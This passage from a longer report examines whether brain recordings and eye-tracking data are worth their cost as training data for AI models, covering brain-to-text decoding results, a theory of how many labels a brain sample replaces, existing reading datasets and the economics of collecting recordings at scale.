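The best-known evidence that more brain data helps comes from decoding. Meta's *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026) presents Brain2Qwerty v2, a system that uses MEG recordings to reconstruct what people are typing. Nine people each typed for ten hours, producing 22,000 sentences in total. The system got 39% of words wrong on average.

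This is impressive for a method that needs no surgery, although it requires a room-sized scanner, as The Next Web notes in *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026). Such systems might rely on the timing of the keystrokes instead of brain activity. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) tests this by replacing the MEG signals used by Brain2Qwerty with artificial ones that preserve only the timing. Its character accuracy, averaged so that rare letters count as much as common ones, fell from 34.9% to 6.8%, close to the 3.45% expected by chance. Timing therefore explains very little of the result. Systems that decode whole words did better on artificial signals, so their scores need more caution.

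Brain2Qwerty's final sentences also depend on a language model that corrects the decoder's guesses. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), which describes the first version, one person typed "EK BENEFUCUI SYOERA KIS RUESGIS" and the system produced the correct Spanish sentence, "EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS". The character error rate before this correction is therefore a better measure of what the brain data contribute.

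According to *Text Without Typing*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, that error rate was roughly 50% with 20 hours of recordings and 25% with 90 hours, with no sign of levelling off. The website gmagazine describes the system's accuracy as rising with the logarithm of the amount of data. If so, each doubling of the hours removes about 11.5 percentage points of error:

error = 50 − 11.5 · log₂(hours / 20)

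This can't continue for long, because the error would reach zero at 405 hours. A common alternative is a power law, in which each doubling removes the same fraction of the remaining error instead of the same number of points. Both curves fit the two published figures, but they imply very different costs:

| Character error | Total hours, logarithmic law | Total hours, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (reached) | 90 | 90 |
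| 20% | 122 | 146 |
| 15% | 164 | 273 |
| 10% | 222 | 657 |
| 5% | 300 | 2,960 |

Under the logarithmic law, each five-point improvement takes about 35% more new recording than the one before. Under the power law, the last step in the table takes 2,300 hours. The true curve may follow neither law, since errors in the recordings could stop progress earlier.

Brain2Qwerty is only indirect evidence about training data for language models. Its participants were typing, so much of the signal may come from planning and making finger movements, and the researchers used the recordings to improve a decoder, not a language model. It does show that a network can keep extracting more from noisy brain data as the hours of recording increase.

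It also shows that combining recordings from different people can help, which matters because few people would spend hundreds of hours in a scanner. Systems trained separately for each typist had a median word error rate of 66.5%, and training on all nine typists together reduced it to 47.8%. Freteault and colleagues, by contrast, found that models tuned on one person often matched or beat models tuned on the group. The amount of data may explain the difference. Each typist supplied only ten hours, while each *Friends* viewer supplied 36, so other people's recordings may have added less to a viewer's own.

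For a developer, the size of the model may matter more than the number of hours of brain recordings. Moussa and colleagues found that brain-tuning helped less when they used less brain data, and also when they used larger models with the same data. Their main experiments used models with 90 million parameters, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 is nearly 800 times larger. If the trend continues, developers would need many more hours of recordings to get the same gain from a large model. This doesn't account for how much ordinary training data each hour could replace.

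## How much ordinary training data is a brain recording worth?

A developer deciding whether to pay for brain recordings needs to know how many ordinary training examples they would replace. In 2026, researchers derived a formula for this number in a simplified setting, where a model learns a task partly from labelled examples and partly from recordings of people's brains. Language models are more complex than this, but the formula shows which quantities matter and how quickly the benefit of adding more recordings shrinks.

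### Learning from labels and from brains

Suppose the task is to predict how much people will like a photograph. In the theory, a photograph is a list of d_x numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and the correct answer is a weighted sum of those numbers plus random noise. The model has to estimate the weights. Each labelled photograph gives only one piece of noisy information about all the weights combined, so a model with 4,096 weights needs many thousands of labels to estimate them well.

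The theory treats the brain in the same way. The brain reduces the photograph to a smaller number of features, d_ℓ, each of which is also a weighted sum of pixels, and the scanner records noisy mixtures of these features. Training then has two stages:

1. From photographs paired with brain recordings, the model estimates which features the brain responds to.
2. From photographs paired with labels, the model estimates the weights for the task. A penalty discourages it from relying on anything outside the brain's features.

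The two stages can use different photographs, and the people in the scanner don't have to do the task. Their recordings only provide hints about which features of a picture may be useful, not answers to the task. If the brain ignores small differences in brightness between two corners of a picture, the model will use those differences only if the labels strongly support doing so.

Brain-tuning works in much the same way, but without the penalty in the second stage. A strong penalty helps when labels are few but hurts when there are many, because it stops the model from learning the parts of the task that the brain's features leave out. The results below assume that the developer always chooses the best penalty strength.

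### The exchange rate

Let ε(n_B, n_T) be the model's error after training on n_B brain samples and n_T labelled examples. A brain sample is one recorded response to one input. The exchange rate, ρ, is the number that makes the two sides of this equation equal:

ε(n_B, n_T) = ε(0, n_T + ρ·n_B)

For example, if 1,000 brain samples reduce the error by as much as 500 more labels would, ρ is 0.5. For a developer who already has plenty of labels, the theory leads to this formula:

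ρ = σ_y²(d_x − d_ℓ)² / (d_x · [m²·n_B + (d_x − d_ℓ)·δ])

Here σ_y² is the amount of noise in the labels. The noisier the labels, the more of them a brain sample can replace. The misalignment, m, measures how much of the task lies outside the brain's features. If the task's weights have a total squared size of 1, m² is the share of that total outside those features. δ measures how much noise interferes with finding the relevant features from recordings.

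The exchange rate falls as recordings accumulate because the number of brain samples, n_B, is in its denominator. The first few hours of recordings give the model a fairly good estimate of which features the brain uses, and later hours refine it.

The researchers simulated an fMRI experiment with images of 64 by 64 pixels, which gives 4,096 inputs. They assumed 410 brain features, a misalignment of 0.05 and one brain sample every two seconds, or 1,800 an hour. Their noise settings make δ roughly 0.5. If the labels contain as much noise as signal (σ_y² = 1), the formula gives these values:

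| Hours of fMRI | Labels replaced in total | Average per brain sample | Labels replaced by one more sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,200 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 32,000 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 260,000 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 940,000 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1,270,000 | 0.07 | 0.003 |

For the first hundred hours, a brain sample is worth slightly more than a label. After 10,000 hours, it takes about 360 more brain samples to replace one label.

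### Why the total has a ceiling

Multiplying ρ by n_B gives the total number of labels replaced. As n_B grows, this total approaches a fixed limit:

ceiling = σ_y²(d_x − d_ℓ)² / (d_x·m²)

With the same numbers, the limit is 3,686² / (4,096 × 0.0025), or about 1.3 million labelled examples, however many brains the researchers record. The limit exists because even perfect knowledge of the brain's features leaves out part of the task, and the model can learn that part only from labels.

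The ceiling is very sensitive to misalignment. Doubling m cuts it to a quarter. A value of 0.05 is also generous, since it means that the brain's features capture 99.75% of what the task depends on. The researchers acknowledge that they chose conditions favourable to brain data. Less favourable values give much lower ceilings:

| Share of the task outside the brain's features (m²) | Misalignment (m) | Ceiling, in labelled examples |
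|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.05 | 1,330,000 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 330,000 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 33,000 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 6,600 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 3,700 |

The last row is roughly what a developer would get from recordings of pure noise. The model would pick 410 features at random, and these would capture about a tenth of the task. The formula still gives a value of 3,700 labels because the penalty reduces overfitting by shrinking the model's weights, and the comparison model has no such penalty. Ordinary weight decay, with no brain data, would be worth about 4,100 labels in the same setting.

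The researchers also found that a model can appear to improve when it is fitted to uninformative brain data, which is another reason to compare small gains with those from shuffled recordings.

Software can keep getting better at reading the brain with more recordings long after those recordings have stopped being useful for training a different model. A ceiling on that usefulness is therefore consistent with the results of *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues, 2025), which combined 498 hours of recordings from 84 people looking at pictures. The software's ability to work out what a person was seeing improved with the logarithm of the amount of data, and the researchers saw no plateau.

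Banville and colleagues also found that the improvement came mainly from recording each person for longer, and that adding more people helped little. The theory treats all brain samples as if they came from one brain, so it probably overstates the value of each sample when recordings are pooled from many people.

### Large savings on small datasets

Brain data matters less as a dataset grows because its value has a fixed ceiling. The next table uses the same favourable numbers and assumes that the developer has unlimited recordings, so the model learns the brain's features exactly.

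| Labels used with brain data | Labels needed without it | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 640,000 | 84% |
| 1 million | 2.2 million | 54% |
| 10 million | 11.3 million | 12% |
| 100 million | 101.3 million | 1.3% |

This fits the experiments with eye-tracking and brain recordings, where gains tended to be largest on tasks with few training examples. It also means a large percentage gain in a small experiment is weak evidence of how large the gain would be at a larger scale.

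The savings also depend on what the model encounters after training, and are larger if the new inputs differ from the training data mostly in ways that the brain ignores. For example, the better answers in a reward model's training data might happen to contain more bullet points. If readers' brains responded to the content of the answers and hardly at all to the bullet points, the penalty would discourage reliance on formatting. The model would then make fewer mistakes on new answers where the bad ones also had bullet points.

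In the simulated fMRI experiment, 1,000 hours of recordings saved a larger percentage of labels the more the test images shifted towards differences that the brain ignores. The percentage was small when most of the differences were ones the brain responds to. This gives some theoretical support to the claim that brain data makes models more robust, meaning better able to cope with unfamiliar inputs. The benefit also levelled off here as the amount of brain data increased.

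### When are recordings worth their price?

A developer with a fixed budget can spend it on labels, which cost c_T each, or on brain samples, which cost c_B each. According to the theory, a developer with a large budget should buy some brain data only if F is greater than 1:

F = (c_T / c_B) · ((d_x − d_ℓ) / d_x) · (σ_y² / δ)

The first factor is the price of a label relative to a brain sample. If a brain sample costs ten times as much as a label, this factor is 0.1. The second is the share of the input that the brain data lets the model treat as probably irrelevant, which is 90% in the fMRI example. The third compares the difficulty of learning the task from noisy labels with the difficulty of learning the relevant features from noisy recordings.

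Multiplying the second and third factors gives the exchange rate for the first brain sample, so F > 1 means that this sample replaces more labels than its price would buy. The exchange rate only falls after that, so if the first sample isn't worth buying, no later one is either.

The value of δ also has to be positive. At zero, the brain's features suit the task no better than randomly chosen ones. Below zero, they suit it worse than random ones, and estimating them more accurately makes the model worse.

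When both conditions hold, brain data has the same effect as a fixed addition to the label budget:

extra budget = c_T · ceiling · (1 − 1/√F)²

Suppose that labels cost one cent each, the ceiling is 1.3 million labels and F is 4. The term in brackets is then a half, its square is a quarter, and the extra budget is about $3,300. That would save a developer about 3% on a label budget of $100,000, but a trivial share of a $10 million one.

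In the simulated fMRI experiment, the developer should buy no brain data once a brain sample costs 20 times as much as a label. That simulation favoured brain data more than the examples above, because the labels had only a tenth of the recordings' signal-to-noise ratio.

Real fMRI probably costs well above that price. Banville and colleagues estimate that an hour of recording costs very roughly $935 with a standard fMRI scanner and $263 with EEG. Suppose a labeller earns $15 an hour and labels a picture every two seconds, the same pace as the simulated scanner. A label then costs 0.8 cents and an fMRI sample costs 52 cents, or 62 times as much. A developer would need about 410 hours of scanning, costing around $380,000, to replace half the ceiling of 1.3 million labels. The labeller would provide those labels for $5,500. If the labels were ten times noisier, the scans would replace ten times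 as many, but those labels would still cost only $55,000.

The ratio for EEG is about 18 at the same pace, just under the 20 at which fMRI stopped being worthwhile. But EEG is noisier, which raises δ, so its break-even price should be lower. The cost per sample also depends heavily on the pace. In one of the EEG datasets that Banville and colleagues used, a new picture appeared every tenth of a second, and at that pace a sample costs less than a label. In one of the fMRI datasets, pictures were ten seconds apart, and a sample costs $2.60. However, showing pictures faster makes the brain's responses to them overlap.

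The comparison changes a lot when labels are expensive. If a specialist who earns $100 an hour needs 30 minutes to assess an answer, the label costs $50, nearly a hundred times as much as an fMRI sample. F could then be far above 1. The weak point is misalignment, because the features a specialist relies on may barely register in the brain of someone without the same training. The developer might have to scan specialists, which would make the recordings more expensive too.

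The researchers conclude that brain data is worth collecting only under narrow conditions, and then only as a small supplement to ordinary data. They see an advantage in this, since a modest number of recordings would provide most of the benefit. But it would also limit bulk sales, because a buyer who found recordings useful for a task would soon have enough for it.

### What behaviour can't reveal

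The theory compares brain data with labels, but developers can learn from many other kinds of behaviour. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) proposed the broader test that Donoso borrows, which is that brain data must either reveal what behaviour can't or provide more bits of information per dollar.

Brain recordings might reveal hidden information such as moral judgements and complex emotions, which are hard to label. They might also capture skills that people have trouble explaining, such as avoiding an accident while driving or reading a social situation. In other cases, a developer wants to know the hidden state itself, such as whether someone's praise is sincere.

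These uses are plausible, but brain recordings have to compete with more than simple labels. Mineault and colleagues describe several richer kinds of behavioural data that have improved vision models. In one method, people say which of several pictures are most alike, and researchers use the answers to reorganise a model's internal representations. Another records how uncertain people are about a label. In a third, people click on the parts of an image that matter for recognising it, and researchers train the model to focus on those parts. The resulting models relied less on fragile details and were harder to fool. All three methods need only a computer and a willing participant. To pass the first half of the test, a brain recording has to reveal something that both simple labels and these methods miss.

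### Bits per dollar

The other half of the test is easier to quantify. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Mineault and colleagues cite one estimate that speech conveys an average of 39 bits per second across many languages, and another that a wide range of human behaviour is limited to about 10 bits per second. These figures are hard to reconcile, since speech is a behaviour, so the estimates presumably count information differently. The researchers use the lower figure as their benchmark.

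They then compare it with the rates that brain-computer interfaces had achieved by 2024. These are some of the results:

| Signal | Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Talking | 39 |
| Behaviour in general | Various, estimated limit | 10 |
| Electrodes inside the brain | Decoding speech | 13.33 |
| Electrodes inside the brain | Decoding handwriting | 6.56 |
| fMRI | Decoding text | 6.95 |
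| EEG with flickering targets | Spelling | 16.86 |
| EEG | Free spelling | 1.31 |
| Wearable-type MEG sensors | Spelling | 1.31 |
| Functional ultrasound | Decoding intended movements | 0.087 |
| Near-infrared light (fNIRS) | Choosing among three options | 0.078 |

The highest rate comes from a technique in which the person looks at one of several targets, each flickering at its own frequency, and that frequency shows up in their brain activity. This works well for spelling, but it reveals little except where the person is looking, and an eye tracker could provide much the same information. Mineault and colleagues consider it less relevant to training AI systems.

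fMRI comes within a factor of two of the 10-bit benchmark, but it does far worse once cost comes in. At 6.95 bits per second and $935 an hour, it yields about 27 bits per dollar. EEG spelling, at 1.31 bits per second and $263 an hour, yields about 18. A person who earns $15 an hour and produces 10 bits per second yields 2,400. By this measure, behaviour beats fMRI by a factor of about 90.

Mineault and colleagues don't expect fMRI to scale up either, because it needs dedicated rooms, technicians and coolant for the magnets. They see it as a way to test ideas on a small scale. For collecting more data, they have more hope for electrodes in or on the brain, and for functional ultrasound, which tracks blood flow with sound waves. Ultrasound's low data rate comes from imaging only a very small patch of brain, and in principle it could image an area thousands of times larger. Electrodes are already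 fast enough, but they require surgery, so for now most participants are patients who need the operation anyway.

The researchers warn that such different tasks and devices are difficult to compare. A more basic problem is that a decoding rate measures how much software can learn from the brain about something the experimenter already knows, such as the text on the screen. A language model already has that text, so all 6.95 bits per second from an fMRI scan could be worthless for training, even though a much smaller amount of information about the reader's reaction could be valuable.

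Preference ratings show that the bit rate may matter little. Someone who takes a minute to choose the better of two answers provides at most one bit, or less than 0.02 bits per second. That rate is lower than any in the table, yet companies pay for such ratings because they can't get the same information from the text. The figures in the table are most useful as a rough upper limit, because a decoder that can recover only one bit per second about a word the person is looking at will probably recover less about a passing doubt.

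### From pictures to text

The formula for the exchange rate comes from a linear theory, but brains and language models are not linear. It also assumes that the developer knows in advance how many features the brain uses. The formula closely matched the researchers' computer simulations, but these used a small version with eight inputs because the full-sized one was impractical to simulate in the same way. The researchers used no real recordings, and nobody has yet measured an exchange rate in a brain-tuning experiment.

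The numbers in the fMRI example were chosen to fit vision. The researchers assumed that the picture accounts for 40% of the variation in a voxel's response to a single viewing, in line with recent fMRI studies of people looking at images. They give no equivalent figures for reading, where each brain image blends the responses to several words.

The ceiling of 1.3 million examples also can't be compared directly with the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3, because the ceiling grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, d_x, and it isn't clear what that number would be for a language model. The exchange rate for the first brain sample is a better guide because it hardly depends on d_x. With the noise levels in the example above, it is never more than about 1.8 labels per sample, so a developer who wants to save billions of examples would need billions of brain samples.

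The biggest gap is that the theory covers labelled tasks, but pretraining needs no labels. As long as developers have unused text, another training example costs them almost nothing, and if c_T is close to zero, F is too.

If existing text ran out, the alternative to buying brain recordings would be paying people to write more. A person who earns $15 an hour and types 40 words a minute produces a word for about 0.6 cents, so an fMRI sample at 52 cents would have to replace more than 80 new words to be worth buying. A reader gets through perhaps six to eight words in the two seconds that a sample takes, so each recorded word would have to replace more than ten new ones. None of the experiments with text models has shown a benefit close to that size.

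There seems to be no comparable estimate for eye movements. In *A Survey on Using Gaze Behaviour for Natural Language Processing*, Mathias, Kanojia and colleagues (2021) describe collecting gaze data as slow and expensive, so they focus on models that learn to predict it. The closest available measurement is that simulated scanpaths helped BERT about as much as 100 extra labels per task, and even that gain may not have come from human eye movements.

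The linear theory gives a rough estimate for eye tracking. Five reading measures per word can identify at most five features, compared with 410 in the fMRI example. Even on the generous assumption that those five features capture half of what a task depends on, the measures would be worth at most about 8,200 labelled examples, given 4,096 inputs and the same label noise as before. Ordinary weight decay alone would provide half of that.

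## How much recorded reading exists, and what does more of it cost?

Researchers have described about 80 datasets of eye movements during reading, covering roughly 10,000 readers. These totals come from adding up the tables in the survey by Jakobi and colleagues, which gives no overall count, and they may include some people more than once. The texts are in 28 languages, counting Mandarin and Cantonese as one. About 33 of the datasets use only English texts.

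The field has grown quickly. One of the earliest datasets, Dundee, came out in 2003 with 20 readers. Most datasets still have fewer than 100, but a few have several hundred, and the largest has 1,718 people reading Chinese sentences. Researchers used to release recordings only on request or not at all, but many now post them on open websites. The survey doesn't report how many of the 80 anyone can download, but its researchers have added all the public ones to a free software library that provides them in a common format.

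Pooling the datasets would still be awkward, because researchers collected them for very different purposes and with different equipment. In a Swedish study of dyslexia, 185 children each read one 46-word text. In an Indian study of sarcasm, seven people read 1,000 sentences. Webcams recorded one dataset at about 25 samples a second, while laboratory trackers recorded others at 2,000.

### The large collections

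*OneStop* (Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues, 2025) is the largest dataset of native English readers. It recorded 360 people in Boston and Haifa reading articles from the Guardian. Each person read ten of the 30 articles, one paragraph at a time, and answered a multiple-choice question after each paragraph. Half of them saw the question before the paragraph as well, so they could search for the answer. Some paragraphs were original and others simplified. At the end, everyone reread two of the articles. The recordings total 152 hours and cover 2.6 million words, counting a word each time someone read it.

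The Multilingual Eye-Movement Corpus (MECO) has more readers but much less reading from each. According to Jakobi and colleagues, 1,189 native speakers of 22 languages read 12 short encyclopedic texts in their own language. Another 1,203 people read texts in English as a foreign language. The project has collected its native-language data in two waves so far, and SR Research, which makes the eye trackers that most of these laboratories use, says in *CASE STUDY* that a third is coming.

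*MultiplEYE*, by Jakobi, Stegenwallner-Schütz and colleagues, describes a newer project whose planned sessions are much longer, at about 90 minutes each. A network of laboratories will record people reading the same ten texts in 35 languages, including Romansh and West Greenlandic. Each laboratory should record at least 100 people. If every language reached that number, the project would have 3,500 readers and more than 5,000 hours of sessions, including time spent on comprehension questions.

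The project's procedures show why this kind of data grows slowly. Before recording anyone, a laboratory has to obtain ethics approval, register its equipment, translate the texts if no translation exists, and test the experiment on two or three people. The central team then has to check those test recordings before the laboratory can start. Some laboratories have no suitable eye tracker, so members have carried trackers across borders and had to deal with insurance and customs.

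### A rough total

The survey doesn't list recording hours, so this estimate is based on OneStop and MECO. OneStop's readers spent about 25 minutes each on the articles. MECO's native English readers read about 1,800 words each, which takes about eight minutes at 238 words a minute, a common estimate of how fast adults read English nonfiction. If the average for all 10,000 readers is between these two times, researchers have recorded about 1,300 to 4,200 hours of reading, or about 18 to 60 million words.

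This estimate is only a guide to the order of magnitude. It leaves out unpublished recordings from laboratories and companies, and brain recordings made without an eye tracker. It also leaves out most of the narrow experiments in which psycholinguists test sentences written for the purpose, because the survey covers only natural or fairly natural texts. Even if the true total were ten times higher, it would be at most about 600 million words, while Meta pretrained Llama 3 on about 11 trillion.

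### Many readers, few texts

The total also doesn't show how little text these people read. Berzak and colleagues compare OneStop with the other public datasets of native English speakers reading ordinary texts. The middle column below gives the length of the texts, and the last column gives the number of words read, counting a word again each time someone reads it.

| Dataset | Native English readers | Words of text | Words recorded |
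|---|---|---|---|
| OneStop | 360 | 35,165 | 2,632,000 |
| GECO | 14 | 56,410 | 774,000 |
| Dundee | 10 | 51,502 | 307,000 |
| ZuCo | 18 | 15,138 | 272,000 |
| Provo | 84 | 2,689 | 226,000 |
| SB-SAT | 66 | 2,539 | 168,000 |
| CELER | 69 | 61,233 | 122,000 |
| MECO (English part) | 46 | 2,109 | 83,000 |
| UCL | 43 | 1,932 | 81,000 |
| Total | 710 | about 229,000 | about 4.7 million |

Together, the texts are about as long as four Agatha Christie novels. They are less varied than that length suggests, because nearly half of OneStop's words come from simplified versions of the rest.

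Psychologists give many people the same text because one person's reading time for a word is very noisy, and averaging over dozens of people shows how hard the word is for readers in general. Researchers who study differences between readers also need everyone to read the same thing. But training a language model requires words in many different contexts. In the Spanish experiment by Travi and colleagues, what the models learned from reading times didn't seem to carry over to words outside the recorded stories.

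Berzak and colleagues say the small size of earlier datasets has held back research on pretraining language models with eye movements, and they hope OneStop will help. But its texts are only about 1/280 as long as the smaller BabyLM dataset, which has 10 million words and is itself tiny for pretraining. Pretraining a model on OneStop would therefore require adding a great deal of text without eye-tracking recordings.

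This shortage of variety would be cheap to fix. If each of OneStop's readers had read different articles, the same sessions would have covered more than two million words of distinct text. CELER partly does this. Each of its readers saw 156 sentences from the Wall Street Journal, half of which no other participant read. A company collecting training data could show most passages to just one or two people.

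Researchers who need recorded reading keep reusing the same few texts. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether people read articles written by a language model more slowly than articles written by people. They had 496 articles and a rewritten version of each. Recording people reading all of them would have taken a large experiment, so they combined four existing datasets (OneStop, GECO, MECO and Provo), totaling 96,433 words of text, and used most of it to train a model that predicts reading times.

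The readers are not very varied either. In OneStop, 73% were students and the average age was just under 23. This lack of variety matters less for basic reading behaviour than for judgements about a chatbot's answers, where a developer would want people who resemble its users.

### Brain recordings made during reading

Far fewer people have read with both an eye tracker and a brain recorder running. The survey lists six datasets that combine eye tracking with EEG. Two of them make up ZuCo, in which 12 and 18 people read English sentences. The others cover 37 people reading Dutch sentences, 30 reading German sentences, and two groups of Serbian schoolchildren, 61 in total, reading a story. Two more datasets, from the Reading Brain Project, combine eye tracking with fMRI for 51 native English speakers and 56 native Mandarin speakers, who each read five short English science texts totaling about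 1,500 words.

A more recent dataset has longer recordings. *Reading Observed At Mindless Moments (ROAMM)* recorded EEG and eye movements from 44 people, each reading five Wikipedia articles of about 2,200 words. The recordings total 50 hours, of which 29 show people reading a page for the first time. The rest covers instructions, questions, rereading and reports of mind-wandering.

The study's purpose was to collect those reports. Whenever readers noticed that their minds had drifted, they pressed a key and marked the words where they thought the drift had begun and ended. They did this on 45% of pages, and the marked episodes add up to 2.2 hours. That is a lower limit, because people don't always notice when their minds drift and the software accepted only one report per page. For a developer, these hours are worse than missing data, because the file shows eyes moving across the words while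 the brain signal may have little to do with what they mean. Other reading datasets must contain such episodes too, but don't mark where they are.

Together, these datasets cover about 310 people. Researchers have many more hours of recordings of people listening to stories or reading one word at a time, including those d'Ascoli and colleagues used, but these don't show how people read a page at their own pace.

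### Where the money goes

OneStop's participants in Boston received $25 for a session that lasted a little under an hour. Less than half of that hour was spent reading articles:

| Part of an average OneStop session | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Reading articles | 26 |
| Questions, instructions, practice and titles | 18 |
| Breaks and calibration | 11 |

Calibration takes so long because readers keep shifting position. Before each paragraph, a letter appeared where the first word would be, and the reader had to hold their gaze on it for a quarter of a second. If they didn't do so within four seconds, the software started a new calibration. This happened an average of 6.7 times per session, in addition to three scheduled calibrations. With these recalibrations, the average error was about seven tenths of a letter's width, and in a sample that the researchers checked by hand, the software had assigned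 only about 4% of fixations to the wrong line.

Participants received $25 for 26 minutes of article reading, so an hour costs $58 in participants' pay. A laboratory also has to pay for staff and equipment. The next table uses the real payment to participants and invented but plausible figures for the other costs.

| Item | Cost per session |
|---|---|
| Participant's pay | $25 |
| Experimenter, 1.5 hours at $30 | $45 |
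| A $40,000 eye tracker used for 2,000 sessions | $20 |
| Total | $90 |

On these assumptions, an hour of article reading costs about $210. Paying the experimenter is the largest expense, because someone has to greet each reader, adjust the equipment and stay in the room. The table leaves out rent, software, and the months that researchers spend designing an experiment and preparing texts.

It also leaves out failed sessions. OneStop excluded people who didn't finish, usually because of trouble with tracking or calibration. In the mind-wandering study, researchers recruited 58 people but could use data from only 44. The others had equipment problems, unfinished sessions, recordings of only one eye or missing personal details. A laboratory with the same losses would need to recruit 132 people for every 100 usable recordings, which would raise the cost by up to a third.

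The MultiplEYE laboratories avoid some data loss by publishing every recording with a report on its quality, so each user can decide what to exclude. This suits machine learning developers, who may prefer a large noisy dataset to a small clean one. Noisy recordings also help people who write software to correct for drift.

Brain recordings cost more. Using Banville and colleagues' rough hourly prices for EEG and fMRI, the methods compare as follows:

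| Method | Cost per hour | Words per hour | Cost per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking, as in OneStop | $97 | 7,900 | $12 |
| EEG, as in the mind-wandering study | $263 | 9,600 | $27 |
| fMRI, one word every half second | $935 | 7,200 | $130 |
| Paying someone $15 an hour to type new text | $15 | 2,400 | $6 |

The first row uses the invented figures above, and the third assumes that people read continuously in the scanner, which nobody does. The table leaves out MEG, which is unlikely to be cheaper than EEG because it needs a room-sized scanner, while EEG needs only a cap.

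The last row shows that a laboratory would pay about twice as much to record someone reading a word as a company would pay someone to type a new one, which is a problem for anyone hoping to stretch the supply of text with recordings. Reading is much faster than typing, but the equipment, supervision and interruptions more than cancel out that advantage.

A company could cut the cost a good deal. Suppose one staff member watches four readers at a time, people spend 80% of each paid hour reading, and each tracker lasts 10,000 hours. At the same wages as before, a paid hour would cost about $37 and cover 11,400 words, or $3.20 per 1,000 words. Most of that is the reader's pay, which better engineering would not reduce. Dropping the questions would save time, but they encourage people to read attentively.

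### Conduit's basement

Conduit, a San Francisco start-up that wants to build software that turns thoughts into text, has already tried to collect brain recordings in this more industrial way. According to Tom's Hardware's *Basement AI lab captures 10,000 hours of brain scans*, the company says it recorded about 10,000 hours from thousands of people in six months, using booths in a basement. It believes this is the largest dataset of its kind.

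In a two-hour session, each of Conduit's participants wears a helmet that weighs about four pounds and talks to a chatbot rather than reading. They speak aloud or type on a simplified keyboard. Conduit built the helmet because no product on sale combined the sensors it wanted. These include EEG and near-infrared light, which tracks blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. The company began with rigid tasks but switched to free conversation after noticing that the data were better when people were interested.

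Much of what Conduit records is therefore speech and typing. Its models are meant to infer what someone means in the seconds before they say or type it. Such recordings are closer than recordings of readers to Donoso's example of a person choosing their next word, and the sessions also produce new human text as a by-product. But the recordings would contain ordinary reading only when participants read the chatbot's replies, and muscle activity from speaking and typing interferes with EEG.

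Conduit at first tried to suppress noise in its recordings. Staff wrapped equipment in rubber and eventually switched off the mains power and ran everything on batteries to get rid of electrical interference. They had to keep changing the heavy batteries, and the recordings developed gaps. Conduit later went back to mains power. It says that once it had 4,000 to 5,000 hours of data, its model began to work across different people, booths and equipment, so suppressing every source of noise mattered less.

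That is plausible, since a network trained on thousands of recordings with the same interference can learn to ignore it. If the claim is right, large collections could use cheaper rooms and less careful staff than a university laboratory does. But the company had not published its decoding results when it made the claim, so outsiders couldn't tell how well the model worked or whether cleaner data would have improved it. Conduit also has at most a few hours from each of thousands of participants, the opposite of what worked best for Banville and colleagues.

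Conduit says it cut the cost of each additional usable hour by about 40% between May and October. The savings came mostly from better organisation. Its software began to detect faulty recordings during a session, when staff could still fix the problem, and cameras let one person supervise several booths. The company also varied its prices with demand and overbooked sessions to keep the helmets in use for 20 hours a day.

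A small operation can collect 10,000 hours. Over six months, that is about 55 hours a day, which three booths could supply if people used them for most of a 20-hour day. If Conduit paid participants $25 an hour, about the same rate as OneStop, they would have received $250,000 in total. Thirty booths used as heavily could collect 100,000 hours in the same time, if the company could find enough people.

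By comparison, laboratories have published perhaps 1,300 to 4,200 hours of eye-tracking data in more than two decades. The two kinds of recording aren't interchangeable, but the gap suggests that the shortage comes more from small research budgets than from any physical limit. Paying all of OneStop's participants cost about $9,000. Conduit evidently thinks the larger scale is worth more effort, since it is still hiring. Ynetnews' *Chess prodigy leaves OpenAI to build startup turning thoughts directly into text* reports that the researcher Naomi Bashkansky left OpenAI to join Conduit in July.

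### What would it cost to read everything?

At 238 words a minute, a person reads 14,280 words an hour, or about 19,000 tokens. OneStop's ordinary readers were slightly faster, at roughly 250 words a minute, though that includes some rereading. The table shows how long it would take people to read collections of different sizes once, and what they would earn at $25 an hour.

| Text to read | Tokens | Hours of reading | Readers' pay |
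|---|---|---|---|
| The smaller BabyLM dataset | 13 million | 700 | $17,500 |
| The larger BabyLM dataset | 133 million | 7,000 | $175,000 |
| 1% of Llama 3's training data | 150 billion | 7.9 million | $200 million |
| All of Llama 3's training data | 15 trillion | 790 million | $20 billion |
| The effective stock of public text | 300 trillion | 16 billion | $400 billion |

Reading the whole stock of text once would take eight million people working full-time for a year. If 10,000 hours of recording were all reading, they would cover about 190 million tokens, less than a millionth of the stock.

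The $400 billion is a minimum, because it assumes that people read for every minute they are paid and that trackers and staff are free. The total would be about $700 billion at the $3.20 per 1,000 words of the efficient operation described above, and $2.8 trillion at OneStop's $12. The 300 trillion figure includes repetition, so recording each text once might cost a third as much. That is still far more than the $7 billion that Depue estimates developers spend on data vendors in a year.

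One percent of that spending, or $70 million, would pay for about 780,000 sessions like OneStop's, covering 5.7 billion words. That is a lot of recorded reading by academic standards, but only about one word for every 2,000 in Llama 3's training data, so the recordings would have to improve how the model handles all the other text.

Covering the whole stock would make little sense anyway. If the gains are logarithmic, as Vaidya and colleagues found with brain recordings, each of the first few hours helps far more than each later hour, and a developer would do better to choose passages carefully than to keep recording ordinary news articles.

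Recording every text is more realistic when the collection is small. *Seeing Eye to AI*, for example, trained its reward models on about 6,000 pairs of answers per dataset. If an answer averages 200 words (an invented figure), the 12,000 answers in a dataset contain 2.4 million words, slightly less than OneStop's participants read. One person could read them all in about 170 hours, for $4,200 in pay. With staff, equipment and interruptions as frequent as OneStop's, the total would be around $30,000. A developer that already pays people to compare answers could afford to record them as they read, even in a laboratory.

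## Can cheaper signals or simulated readers replace laboratory recordings?

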